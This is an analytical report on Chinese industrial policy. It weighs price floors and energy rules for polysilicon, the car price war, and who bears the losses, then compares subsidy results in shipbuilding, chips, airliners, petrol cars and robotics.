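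The effect of a price floor depends on whose cost it uses. If each firm must cover its own cost, efficient firms can still undercut inefficient ones, and some inefficient firms will have to close. A floor near the industry's average cost stops efficient firms from using their advantage and protects the others. Cost per tonne also depends on output. The polysilicon maker in the earlier example has a full cost of 50,000 yuan a tonne at full output. At half output, it spreads the cost of its plant over half as many tonnes, and its full cost rises to 65,000 yuan a tonne. A floor based on actual output would therefore rise when demand fell.

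The third measure is a set of energy standards that take effect on 1 January 2027. Existing polysilicon plants of the most common type may use energy equal to at most 6.3 kilograms of coal per kilogram of polysilicon, and new ones 5.5. The draft limit for existing plants was 6.4. One industry estimate suggests that this small change cuts the share of capacity that would comply from 84% to about 45%, according to pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026). A large producer told OPIS only that the change could affect at least 10% of capacity.

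Either way, the standards will probably close less capacity than the higher estimate implies. A plant that now uses 6.4 kilograms needs to cut its energy use by less than 2% to comply. It could do so by raising output, which lowers energy use per kilogram but adds to the glut. Many of the worst plants already stand idle, so closing them would not reduce production. The largest producers comply easily; Tongwei uses about 5.65 kilograms. Tongwei's management expects the standards to force out outdated capacity from January, but one industry source told OPIS that any real effect is unlikely before 2028.

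So far the campaign has done more to raise prices than to bring supply into line with demand. Polysilicon output averaged about 90,000 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026 and about 117,000 in the third quarter, when the pledge was supposed to restore discipline. Higher prices were not the only cause, because cheap hydropower raises production in south-western China every summer. Daqo, which signed the pledge, made 72.5% more polysilicon in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Output did not fall until October, when the eight producers met again to discuss cuts, and part of that fall was seasonal. In *Liu Hanyuan: Polysilicon Is Best Placed to Beat Involution*, Li Xiuzhong (2026) reports that Liu himself said in November that the results were not significant.

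Lü proposes that every polysilicon maker run at about half of capacity until demand catches up. He thinks the adjustment will be complete when the industry can run at about 70%. If nobody builds another plant, reaching that level would require a 40% rise in demand, which would take three and a half years at 10% annual growth or seven years at 5%. His plan would spread the production cuts evenly, but it would also keep high-cost plants open and remove much of the reward for efficiency.

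The campaign shows little sign of having worked in cars, where the margin hit a record low in September. The government also extended it to exports that month, when it issued guidelines that told carmakers to avoid frequent and steep price changes abroad, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues First Overseas Compliance Rules for Carmakers* (2026).

### Do low profits mean the policy failed?

Most of the people quoted against the price war speak for producers, who would benefit from higher prices, but buyers have gained from it. Wu and Lin report an estimate by Jiang Han, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal, that a carmaker makes only about 1,500 yuan in profit on an electric car that sells for 100,000 yuan. If the carmaker charged 5,000 yuan more and sold just as many cars, its owners would gain what its customers lost. Low profits of this kind move money from shareholders to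 buyers without making the country poorer.

China can make about 3.5 million tonnes of polysilicon a year, but demand in 2027 is estimated at about 1.5 million. The workers, steel and electricity used to build the excess capacity could have produced something else. Much less spare capacity would have held prices down just as well.

The return on public money also depends on who the buyers are. Chinese carmakers earn more on each sale abroad than at home, so Chinese drivers get most of the benefit of the price war. When a Chinese firm exports solar panels below cost, its shareholders and lenders pay for a discount to foreigners. China may still value the customers or political influence that come with those exports, but these are harder to count as a return.

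The leading solar firms have kept improving their products so far, despite worries that firms without profits would stop. LONGi kept losing money while it moved to back-contact modules, which have all their wiring behind the cells, where it does not block light. These modules made up more than 65% of its shipments in the first nine months of 2026, and their gross margin rose by more than 6 percentage points in the third quarter. Jinko also upgraded its production lines. Both firms were spending money earned or borrowed earlier, so their progress is weaker evidence of what would happen after several more years of losses.

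The evidence is therefore more favorable for cars than for solar. The best carmakers are profitable, and most of the money the others have lost went to Chinese buyers. In solar, even the leading firms have not earned enough since 2023 to cover their costs, and about half of the industry's capacity is idle. These results count against solar under Bastable's test, which is whether later gains repay the early losses, although buyers' gains should be counted too.

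### Who pays, and whether cities can afford another round

Shareholders have borne the first losses. Tongwei's shares fell by 40% and LONGi's by 32% between the start of 2026 and early November, while the main Shanghai index fell by 7%. Five of the largest solar firms also cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, nearly a third of their staff, according to Reuters calculations.

Suppliers lose business when their customers stop expanding. Profit at Maxwell, which makes equipment for solar cell factories, fell from 134 million yuan in the second quarter to 34 million in the third. Carmakers have also made suppliers wait months for their money, in effect borrowing from them without interest. In June 2025 BYD, Geely and other large carmakers promised to pay within 60 days. If they keep that promise, more of the financial strain will show up as debt on their own books.

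Banks have mostly postponed their losses. LONGi's debts and other liabilities rose from 57% of its assets in late 2023 to 67% in September 2026. Liabilities exceed 80% of assets at five of the 22 core solar firms, and one firm owes more than its assets are worth. Daqo, at 10%, could survive much longer. Loans from the last building boom are now coming due, and some analysts expect this to force more firms out in the first half of 2027. If banks extend the loans instead, the losses will stay hidden longer. The state owns most of the large banks, so the public would eventually bear much of the cost.

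When a factory makes no profit, the city collects no corporate income tax from it, any shares the city bought lose value, and the land the city provided cheaply brings in nothing more. These losses add to a much larger problem. Local governments' income from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to China's finance ministry. Many had also borrowed through companies they own to keep the debt off their official books. The ministry put this hidden debt at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, and Beijing has since let local governments replace 10 trillion of it with official bonds. The bonds carry lower interest, but cities still have to repay them.

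Households bear these losses through worse public services or higher fees when cities economise, and through taxes if Beijing steps in. Buyers gain from lower prices, but they are not always the households that bear the losses. For example, a family in a poor city with a failed car plant may never have bought an electric car.

Cities now earn less from residential land, so it is harder for them to afford to attract industry with cheap factory sites. Richer cities can still invest, and state-owned banks and national funds can replace some of the local money. A new round of support would probably involve more borrowing and fewer cities, which might reduce the copying that led to overcapacity. But heavily indebted cities are less willing to close existing factories, because closing them means admitting that the investment is lost.

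## Ships, chips, airliners and petrol cars: cases with weaker results

Judging China's industrial policy by solar panels, electric cars and batteries alone counts the successes and leaves out money spent elsewhere. Suppose a government spends 10 on each of ten industries. Two return 40 each and the other eight return 1 each. The two winners repay their cost four times over, but the whole programme costs 100 and returns 88.

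Critics can also choose cases that suit their argument. *Chinese Industrial Policy: Anchor, Not Engine*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that failures greatly outnumber successes in aircraft and semiconductors, two of the hardest industries to enter. The ten sectors of Made in China 2025 are a fairer sample, because Beijing published the list before anyone knew the results. According to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, Chinese firms in most of these sectors have moved closer to the technological frontier but still trail foreign firms in global revenue, market share and the most advanced products.

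### Ships: a large market share at a high price

China built less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. In 2002 its premier, Zhu Rongji, said the country hoped to become the largest shipbuilder by 2015, and the five-year plan for 2006–2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Shipyards received cheap coastal land, quick licences, cheap steel, export credit and low-interest loans. China overtook South Korea and Japan in 2009.

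Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated what this cost and achieved. They used quarterly records for 1998 to 2013 from 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards, along with the Chinese yards' accounts.

Nobody publishes the subsidies, so the researchers inferred them from what firms did. If a yard built more ships after 2006 than its size, its location and the prices of ships and steel would explain, they concluded that its costs had fallen and counted the unexplained part as a production subsidy. They estimated investment and entry subsidies similarly, from unexplained rises in investment and in the number of new yards.

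Estimated shipbuilding subsidies for 2006–2013 total 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), almost half of the industry's revenue in those years. Subsidies for new entrants make up 431 billion of it, production subsidies 156 billion and investment subsidies 37 billion. The entry figure is probably the least certain, because excessive optimism during the shipping boom could also have drawn in new yards, and the model would count that effect as a subsidy.

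The support raised China's share of the world market from 29% to about 42%. But 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. Lower ship prices saved shipowners around the world 290 billion yuan, but Chinese owners placed less than 10% of the orders, so foreigners received much of the benefit, as they did with solar panels.

To estimate the long-run return, the researchers simulated the industry to 2050 with different subsidies in place.

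| Subsidies in place | Extra profit for Chinese yards per yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| Investment only | 0.74 |
| Production only | 0.50 |
| Entry only | 0.32 |
| All three, as in reality | 0.18 |

City solar subsidies appear to have done better, with a profit of roughly 33 cents per dollar of subsidy before fixed costs. Production and investment subsidies for ships each generated about 1.5 yuan of revenue per yuan of subsidy, compared with $1.65 per dollar for solar.

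Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, high-cost yards that would not otherwise have opened. Between 2006 and 2013, 143 yards entered, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies. Yards of above-median efficiency received only 49% of the entry subsidies, but they received 82% of the production subsidies because efficient yards build more ships. New yards were also idle more often than older ones. Production and investment subsidies then kept many of the weak entrants in business, so the three subsidies together returned less than any one alone.

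Poor timing lowered the return. Chinese governments paid out 90% of the money during the boom of 2006–2008, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. In the model, production and investment subsidies return 38% if yards receive them in the boom and 70% if they receive the same amount in the slump that followed.

The government stopped approving new shipyards in 2009 and later drew up a "White List" of yards to get priority for support. The researchers calculate that subsidising only the 56 most profitable yards after 2013 would have returned 71%, against 37% for subsidising all yards. The government's list included only 31 of those 56 and favoured state-owned firms.

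The shipbuilding study also found no learning by doing. Costs at Chinese yards tended to rise as their cumulative output grew. Most of these yards built bulk carriers and tankers, whose technology is decades old, so there was little left to learn. The infant-industry argument therefore does not support these subsidies, though it may apply to newer types of ship, such as gas carriers, which Chinese yards rarely built at the time.

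A better justification is that more ships made shipping cheaper. The researchers estimate that the subsidies increased China's trade by about $144 billion a year, at an average cost of $11.3 billion. But China's gain from the extra trade is much smaller than the value of that trade, and the researchers do not estimate it. Naval production also rose several-fold in these years, mostly at state-owned yards that build both warships and commercial vessels. The data are too limited to show how much of that rise came from the subsidies.

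*Industrial Policy* (2024), a review by the same economists, found that shipbuilding policies in other countries also had mixed success, sometimes even when judged by growth alone.

### Chips: three national funds

China's main vehicle for funding semiconductors is a national guidance fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of roughly $95 billion. The first round went mainly to chip factories, and the later ones focused more on equipment and materials.

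The Big Fund is now a major owner of China's chip industry. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, as Cao (2026) reports in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder*. It also invests alongside local governments and state banks. For example, its third round took 15% of a company building a chip factory in Wuxi, the city that backed Suntech. A Wuxi investment company took 20%, a policy-finance company took 14%, and the chipmaker Hua Hong holds the rest, according to National Business Daily's *Hua Hong's Wuxi Phase Three Company Raises About $4.16 Billion* (2026).

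Local governments also backed firms that had little chance of success. Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory for advanced chips. Its founders had no record in the industry, but they hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, from Taiwan. They also bought a machine from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, and soon pledged it as security for a bank loan. The district government took the company over in 2020 and dismissed the staff the next year. Hongxin never produced chips commercially.

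In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund. Executives of the company that managed the fund's money were also investigated. In 2025 a court gave Zhao Weiguo a suspended death sentence for corruption. He had chaired the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, which defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Yet Unigroup and the Big Fund had helped to found Yangtze Memory, now China's leading maker of flash memory, in the same city as Hongxin. The scandals are good evidence of weak supervision, but they do not show what share of the money was wasted.

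As of late 2026, results differ greatly by type of chip. Chinese firms are strongest in mature chips, which use older manufacturing processes and go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Customers in China supplied 90.8% of that revenue. SMIC has replaced many imports, but its export position is far weaker than that of Chinese solar or battery firms.

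Memory makers have also had a good year. *Chinese Chipmakers Post Positive Results* (People's Daily, 2026) credits the drive for self-sufficiency. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and has an obvious interest in that explanation. A worldwide rise in memory prices probably helped at least as much.

SMIC has made 7-nanometre processors for Huawei phones since 2023. Smaller numbers denote newer generations, which fit more transistors into the same area. TSMC, which SMIC is trying to catch up with, began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and has since advanced several generations, reaching 2 nanometres in late 2025.

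### The machines China cannot yet replace

SMIC's difficulty begins with lithography, the step that uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a film of water that sharpens the image, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and export controls stop it from selling them to China.

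A DUV machine can print features of the 28-nanometre generation in one exposure. To make 7-nanometre chips, a factory must build each fine pattern from several exposures. Every extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so costs rise and more chips fail.

For years, Chinese factories bought their immersion machines from abroad, mostly from ASML. In July 2026, a state-backed company in Shanghai started producing its own. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) cites a report by The Information that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first units within the year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s.

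The first deliveries do not yet disprove that forecast, because the scale is still small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. Chinese toolmakers do much better in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add layers of material. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the next stage as limited commercial deployment. Chipmakers will want to know how many good wafers the lithography machines produce in a day and how often they stop.

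EUV is further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source with an output of 15 watts and, by its own account, 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production, with problems of power and long-term stability still to be solved. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use EUV in volume, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. The machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer. China has an EUV prototype, but as of August it had made no chips. In October, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still described a large gap with ASML.

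### Airliners: a Chinese aircraft with foreign engines

The state-owned company COMAC, founded in 2008, has spent almost two decades on the C919, a single-aisle airliner meant to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. The C919 first flew in 2017, received Chinese certification in 2022 and began carrying passengers in 2023. Scott Kennedy, who made the electric-car estimate, calculated in 2020 that COMAC had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support.

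China built the aircraft partly to reduce its dependence on other countries. Chinese engineers designed the airframe, but the engines come from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran, and Western firms also supply many of the electronic and control systems. In 2025 the US government suspended licences for engine exports to COMAC for about a month during a trade dispute. A Chinese engine, the CJ-1000A, is in development, but until it enters service a foreign government can stop production of the aircraft.

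By the end of 2025, COMAC had delivered only about 30 C919s, nearly all to Chinese airlines, while Airbus had delivered more than 12,000 A320-family aircraft. That put Airbus more than eight doublings of cumulative production ahead on the learning curve. State-owned airlines can give COMAC a protected market, as the battery whitelist did for CATL, but COMAC cannot build airliners in the hundreds of thousands.

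Selling abroad also requires certification by foreign regulators, who examine the design, the test results and the manufacturing process. The head of Europe's aviation regulator said in 2025 that approving the C919 would take another three to six years. Airlines and regulators also look for years of safe service, which can't be replaced by paying for more tests.

### Petrol cars: partners who had little reason to learn

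Chinese carmakers had access to foreign technology much earlier. Volkswagen set up a joint venture in Shanghai in 1984, and from 1994 foreign firms could own at most half of a car factory in China. The government expected Chinese partners to learn from the foreign ones and eventually make competitive cars of their own.

The joint ventures earned large profits, mostly by selling foreign-designed cars under foreign brands. Their state-owned Chinese partners received a share of the profits whether or not they developed anything. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) cites research by Sabrina Howell, who concluded in 2018 that the joint-venture policy had backfired. She argued that income from the ventures weakened the Chinese partners' incentive to improve their own technology.

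The economist Jie Bai and colleagues found that the strengths of joint-venture cars spread to the Chinese partners' own models, though this explained only a small part of those models' improvement. Workers and parts suppliers also gained skills that electric-car makers later used. But Chery and Geely, two of the most successful Chinese carmakers, developed mainly outside the big joint ventures. Decades of access to foreign know-how did not produce a Chinese rival to Volkswagen or Toyota in petrol cars.

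### What made these industries harder

Rhodium Group finds that Chinese firms advanced most in industries with high capital costs, a large home market, or no established global leader. Chips have the first two, so these features do not guarantee success.

Engineers learn much of the know-how in chips and engines through practice and can't fully write it down. Solar firms could buy complete German production lines and hire scientists trained in Australia. A chipmaker can also buy machines, when export rules allow it, but must still work out how to combine hundreds of steps so that most of the chips work.

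Customers also face different risks. A buyer can accept a solar panel that produces slightly less electricity if it is cheaper, but an airline can't accept an unreliable engine for a lower price. New producers of chips and airliners therefore find it harder to sell their early, imperfect products and to learn from those sales, as producers in other industries did.

Established leaders in these industries also keep improving. ASML, TSMC and the engine makers spend heavily on research, so a subsidised follower can improve quickly and still remain behind. Chinese battery makers, by contrast, overtook Japanese and Korean ones while the market was still young and growing fast.

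Shipbuilding had few of these obstacles, at least for simple ships, and China gained market share quickly. The return was low because entry was too easy and there was little left to learn. State support seems to work best in industries between these extremes, where new firms can make something saleable but still learn a great deal from production.

### Costs across the whole economy

Case studies can't show whether the gains from the successes outweigh the cost of the rest, so some economists have tried to measure Chinese industrial policy as a whole. Their estimates of its cost vary widely.

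| Estimate | Annual cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| CSIS, *Red Ink*, for 2019 | At least 1.73% |
| IMF staff study, 2025 | About 4% |
| Kennedy's revision of the CSIS figure | 4.9% |

The lowest figure comes from *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), which compares China with Brazil, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It puts China's spending at 1.73% of GDP, or $248 billion, which was more than the country's estimated defence budget. That share was over twice South Korea's, the second highest. The researchers left out whatever they could not quantify and chose cautious assumptions about cheap credit and investment funds. The Wire China reported that Kennedy later changed some of those assumptions and arrived at 4.9%, or about $700 billion. The total is therefore very uncertain, but there is little doubt that China ranks first.

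The IMF study *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) uses company accounts and land records to add up cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors. It also estimates how much these and other policies affected productivity by moving workers and capital to less productive uses.

Subsidies cause some Chinese industries to produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers cause others to produce too little. Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that these distortions lower China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%. For example, if the last worker hired at a subsidised factory adds 80 yuan of output an hour but would add 100 yuan at an unsubsidised one, moving that worker would raise output by 20 yuan an hour.

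The 4% and the 1.2% should not be added together, because most of the 4% is money the state transfers to firms, and someone in China still has it. The 1.2% is output that China fails to produce.

Even a government that picks the right industries can leave its country worse off by setting subsidies at the wrong level. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) uses a trade model in which ideal subsidies benefit China considerably. The researchers then set the subsidy for each of 22 sectors at random, between 10% and 190% of its ideal level, and repeated this 1,000 times. Many draws left China worse off, and others produced only small gains. Officials presumably do better than random draws, but they don't know the ideal levels.

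### Do subsidised firms become more productive?

Since 2007, companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. Branstetter and colleagues sorted these payments by purpose and compared them with each firm's productivity. Less productive firms tended to receive more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies were associated with higher employment, but not with faster productivity growth, even when they were meant for research or better equipment.

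These results suggest that officials often use subsidies to protect jobs. They do not prove that the money made firms less productive, because a firm already in decline may attract help and keep declining. The data leave out cheap loans, land and tax relief. Listed firms also tend to be older and larger than the start-ups that infant-industry policy is meant to help. Fang and colleagues, whose tax records cover a broader group of firms, found that productivity rose where governments used research support.

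Branstetter and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting results on Innofund, a central government programme of grants for small technology firms. One found that recipients went on to file more patents and export more than similar firms that got no grant. The other used the programme's internal records to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second method is more convincing because firms near the cut-off are likely to be alike in ways that ordinary data miss.

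Made in China 2025 had a similarly modest effect on listed firms. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) compared firms that the plan favoured with others. The favoured firms were already more productive before the plan. SCCEI's summary of the published version reports that they then spent a larger share of their revenue on research, but showed no clear gains in patents or productivity. The study first appeared three years before the plan's end date, which may have been too early for slow research to pay off.

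### What the averages miss

Defenders of industrial policy reply that such averages leave out its main benefits. A battery factory that loses money while its staff learn looks like a misuse of capital until its costs fall, so an estimate based on how productively firms use capital today would count the early loss and miss much of the later gain. This objection is fair for young industries but weaker for ships, where researchers looked for such learning and did not find it, and for mature listed firms whose productivity remained disappointing after they received the money.

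Productivity figures also leave out the benefit of security. A Chinese lithography machine that costs more and works less well than ASML's would lower measured productivity, but it could be worth a great deal if foreign supplies stopped. The chip programme is best judged partly as insurance against that risk. China already has much of this protection in mature chips, but it remains exposed in advanced chips and airliners despite years of spending.

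An industry may also help later ones. Schindowski and colleagues treat such links between technologies as central to China's industrial planning. Electric cars used batteries first developed for phones and laptops, and the suppliers that grew up around electric cars can sell motors, sensors and batteries to robot makers. These gains don't appear in one industry's profits, and they are hard to trace to a particular subsidy in economy-wide data. The links vary in strength. Shipbuilding, for example, uses less than 1.5% of China's steel, and Barwick and colleagues found little sign that its subsidies helped other domestic industries.

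## Factory robots and humanoids: what the state funds and what industry makes

China makes and installs more factory robots than any other country. The humanoid robot industry is much younger, and since 2025 Chinese governments have announced large funds for humanoids and the AI meant to control them.

### Embodied AI, humanoids and factory robots

*Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, counts a machine as embodied AI if it can take in sights, sounds and touch from its surroundings, decide for itself how to respond, act physically and learn from the result. The machine can have any shape, so a drone, a driverless car, a four-legged robot and a factory arm could all qualify.

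A humanoid is any robot with a roughly human shape, whatever controls it. Many humanoids can do only one narrow job, such as sitting at a reception desk and waving at visitors. A drone that finds its own way around obstacles is closer to embodied AI than a humanoid that repeats a programmed wave. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer treat embodied AI as a spectrum and place the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Shenzhen firm UBTech that can change its own batteries, near the lower end.

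Most factory robots are fixed machines that repeat one task, such as assembling, sorting or moving parts. Factories used them long before generative AI existed. These robots have fewer joints than a humanoid, so they are easier to control, faster and more reliable.

AI can also go into these ordinary machines. The International Federation of Robotics expects factories to adopt AI widely in conventional robots over the next five to ten years, but it does not expect humanoids to become general factory helpers in the near or medium term (*China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026). The federation is a trade body that has long represented makers of conventional robots, so it is not neutral. If it is right, China's first large market for embodied AI may be in factories much like the ones it already has.

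### A decade of support for factory robots

China was already the largest market for factory robots in 2013, but it had far fewer robots per worker than South Korea, Japan or Germany. *Embodied Intelligence* (Cheung, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, traces the policies that followed. Made in China 2025 grouped robots with advanced machine tools as one of its ten sectors. A 2016 plan for the robot industry identified China's reliance on foreign control systems and servo motors, which move a joint to an exact position and hold it there. A second plan, in 2021, aimed to make China a global leader in robotics by 2025.

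Chinese makers supplied 30% of the factory robots installed in China in 2020. Their share reached 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, when they outsold foreign firms at home for the first time, as China Daily reported.

Chinese makers' share then slipped to 55% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Factories in China installed 354,000 robots that year, 59% of the world total. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of them, 15% more than the year before, while installations from foreign suppliers grew by 27%. This is only one year of data, but it shows that foreign makers can still compete in China after a decade of support for their rivals.

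These are shares of units, so a cheap arm counts as much as an expensive one. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, foreign firms such as the Swiss-Swedish ABB and Japan's FANUC still dominate the high end, while Chinese firms lead in cheaper and mid-range models. If the average foreign robot cost twice as much as the average Chinese one, Chinese makers with 55% of the units would have only 38% of the sales value.

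Chinese makers' market share also varies by industry. In 2024 they supplied 85% of the robots that metal and machinery firms in China installed, but only 59% of those that electronics firms installed.

The federation's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to the national strategy of ten years ago. But China also had rising labour costs and huge car and electronics industries, which use more robots than most, so its factories had other reasons to buy them. Branstetter and Li found weak effects for Made in China 2025, which is another reason for caution about crediting policy. There is no study of factory robots comparable to the one of city solar subsidies, so the share of the growth that policy caused is unknown.

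So far the result looks more like China's record in mature chips than its record in solar panels. Chinese firms have replaced many imports of simpler products but have not displaced the leaders in the most demanding ones. Chinese firms still have plenty of room to grow at home, because China has only 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

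### Money for humanoids: pledges and payments

The central government issued its first guidelines specifically for humanoid robots in October 2023. They listed technical problems for firms to solve in a robot's "brain" (perception and decisions), "cerebellum" (balance and movement), limbs, sensors and power supply. In March 2025 the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, named embodied AI as a future industry alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G. The 15th Five-Year Plan made embodied AI a priority for 2026–2030, though as the International Federation of Robotics understands the plan, commercial humanoids are expected only towards the end of that period.

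The announced funds are large, but most of them cover many years and many technologies. The sources are MERICS for the national venture effort, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer for the Beijing and Shanghai funds, and Cheung for the national AI fund.

| Fund | Headline amount | Purpose | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| National venture fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan | Robots and other emerging technologies | Planned investment over 20 years |
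| Beijing city fund | 100 billion yuan | AI and robotics | Pledge over 15 years |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | $8.2 billion | AI, including its physical uses | Size at launch in 2025 |
| Shanghai embodied AI fund | 560 million yuan | Embodied AI | First closing |

At a first closing, a fund's first investors commit money, which managers usually collect later, as they find firms to back. The Shanghai amount is therefore firmer than the others, but it is less than 1% of the Beijing amount.

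Spread evenly, the national venture effort comes to 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) a year for all its technologies. Even by the lower estimate, support for electric vehicles in 2023 was about three times that. Beijing's fund averages less than 7 billion yuan a year, which covers both robots and the rest of AI.

These amounts don't show how much robot makers have received, because guidance funds often invest far less than their headline totals. Fundraising is a better sign of money reaching firms. Humanoid companies raised a record of more than 10 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Cheung. That total doesn't separate state from private investors, but government-led investors supplied most of the outside capital in Chinese venture funds that year, so a good part of the money raised probably came from the state.

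Local governments also offer grants. Jiangsu will pay up to 30 million yuan for a robot manufacturing innovation centre, Guangdong up to 100 million for an approved special project, and Suzhou up to 200 million for a research institution. Few applicants are likely to get the full amount.

Some governments subsidise buyers instead. Beijing's E-Town, a development zone with many robot firms, offers discounts on humanoids. Zhejiang pays 15% of the price of a smart home robot, up to 2,000 yuan. The subsidy reaches that cap at a price of about 13,300 yuan, so it suits household appliances but would make little difference to the price of a full-size humanoid. As with solar panels, a discount in one city can help a manufacturer in another, such as the robot firm Unitree in Hangzhou.

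Governments also pay for facilities that firms can share. The industry ministry and the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up centres where companies can develop and test robots for industrial use, and the ministry has formed a committee to write standards for humanoids. Shared test centres help many firms at once and don't require officials to guess which one will succeed. Fang and colleagues also linked this kind of support to rising productivity.

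It is harder to tell whether local governments are duplicating one another's work. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer find some division of labour. Beijing concentrates on chips, Shanghai on components such as sensors, Guangdong and Zhejiang on complete humanoids, and Hubei on smart vehicles. Each place is building on firms it already has, as Chinese cities tend to do.

Cheung surveyed 30 national and local robot policies from 2015 to 2025 and also found local specialities, such as medical robots in Shanghai. But he describes a "subsidy race" in which each province and city wants to produce the next national champion. Both can be true, because a city can specialise in its plans and still bid for any promising robot firm that is looking for a factory site. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that limited guidance from the central government could lead to the same waste as in electric cars, and that indebted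 local governments may not be able to keep paying.

### What Beijing wants from robots

A 2024 report co-written by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, sets out the economic aims most clearly. As Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer summarise it, the academy imagines robots that learn from their human co-workers through speech, gestures and movement, and eventually replace people as the most flexible part of a production line. That would raise output per worker while a property slump and weak consumer spending are holding back growth.

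Robots could also do jobs that employers struggle to fill, such as work in extreme heat, and help care for the elderly. China's population fell in 2022 for the first time in decades. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, links this decline to the priority Beijing has given robotics since the early 2010s. The government has also begun to raise the retirement age, which was 60 for men and 50–55 for women, but demographers expect this to enlarge the workforce only slightly.

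Not every job is short of workers. MERICS puts youth unemployment at around 17% and notes that China has nearly 300 million migrant workers, most with insecure jobs and little social protection. Robots that do dangerous work nobody wants help China cope with an ageing population, but a robot that replaces a migrant worker leaves that person with no income and a weak safety net, even though it may still raise productivity. Officials prefer to talk about robots "empowering" workers, and the new five-year plan gives more attention to job losses than earlier documents did.

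The military aim is more speculative. PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, has described future robots that would combine vision, sound and touch, and make tactical decisions without waiting for orders. Such robots would be harder to stop by jamming than today's drones, which usually need contact with a human operator. The article shows military interest in these robots, but not that the army is buying them. The army displayed four-legged "robot wolves" at a parade in September 2025, so it is already further along with simpler robots than with humanoids.

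Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state also encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology. Many robot firms try to avoid military work, but MERICS expects this to become harder. A military role would give the government a reason to keep supporting robot makers that never repay the money, as with chips.

Beijing also hopes that other countries will come to depend on Chinese robots. Some influential scientists have the more ambitious goal of building AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, argues that an AI must learn by acting in the physical world before it can do this.

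### How many robots China makes

In 2025 Chinese firms produced about 12,800 humanoids, roughly 90% of the world total, according to MERICS. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* gives the year's output of industrial robots as 773,074, up 28% on 2024, which is about 60 for every humanoid. MERICS uses a lower figure for industrial robots, 556,000, but it comes from a newspaper article of August 2025 and so cannot cover the whole year.

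The official figure is hard to reconcile with the trade body's. If the 354,000 robots installed in China were 59% of the world total, the world installed about 600,000 in 2025, fewer than China's statisticians say China produced. The statisticians probably use a broader definition of a robot, and some of the output may not have been installed yet. A stricter comparison, counting only the 195,000 Chinese robots that factories in China installed, gives about 15 for every humanoid. Output of factory robots is also still growing quickly. *China's Industrial Robot Output Up 26% in October* (Wang, 2026) reports that official output in the first ten months of 2026 was 32.3% higher than a year earlier.

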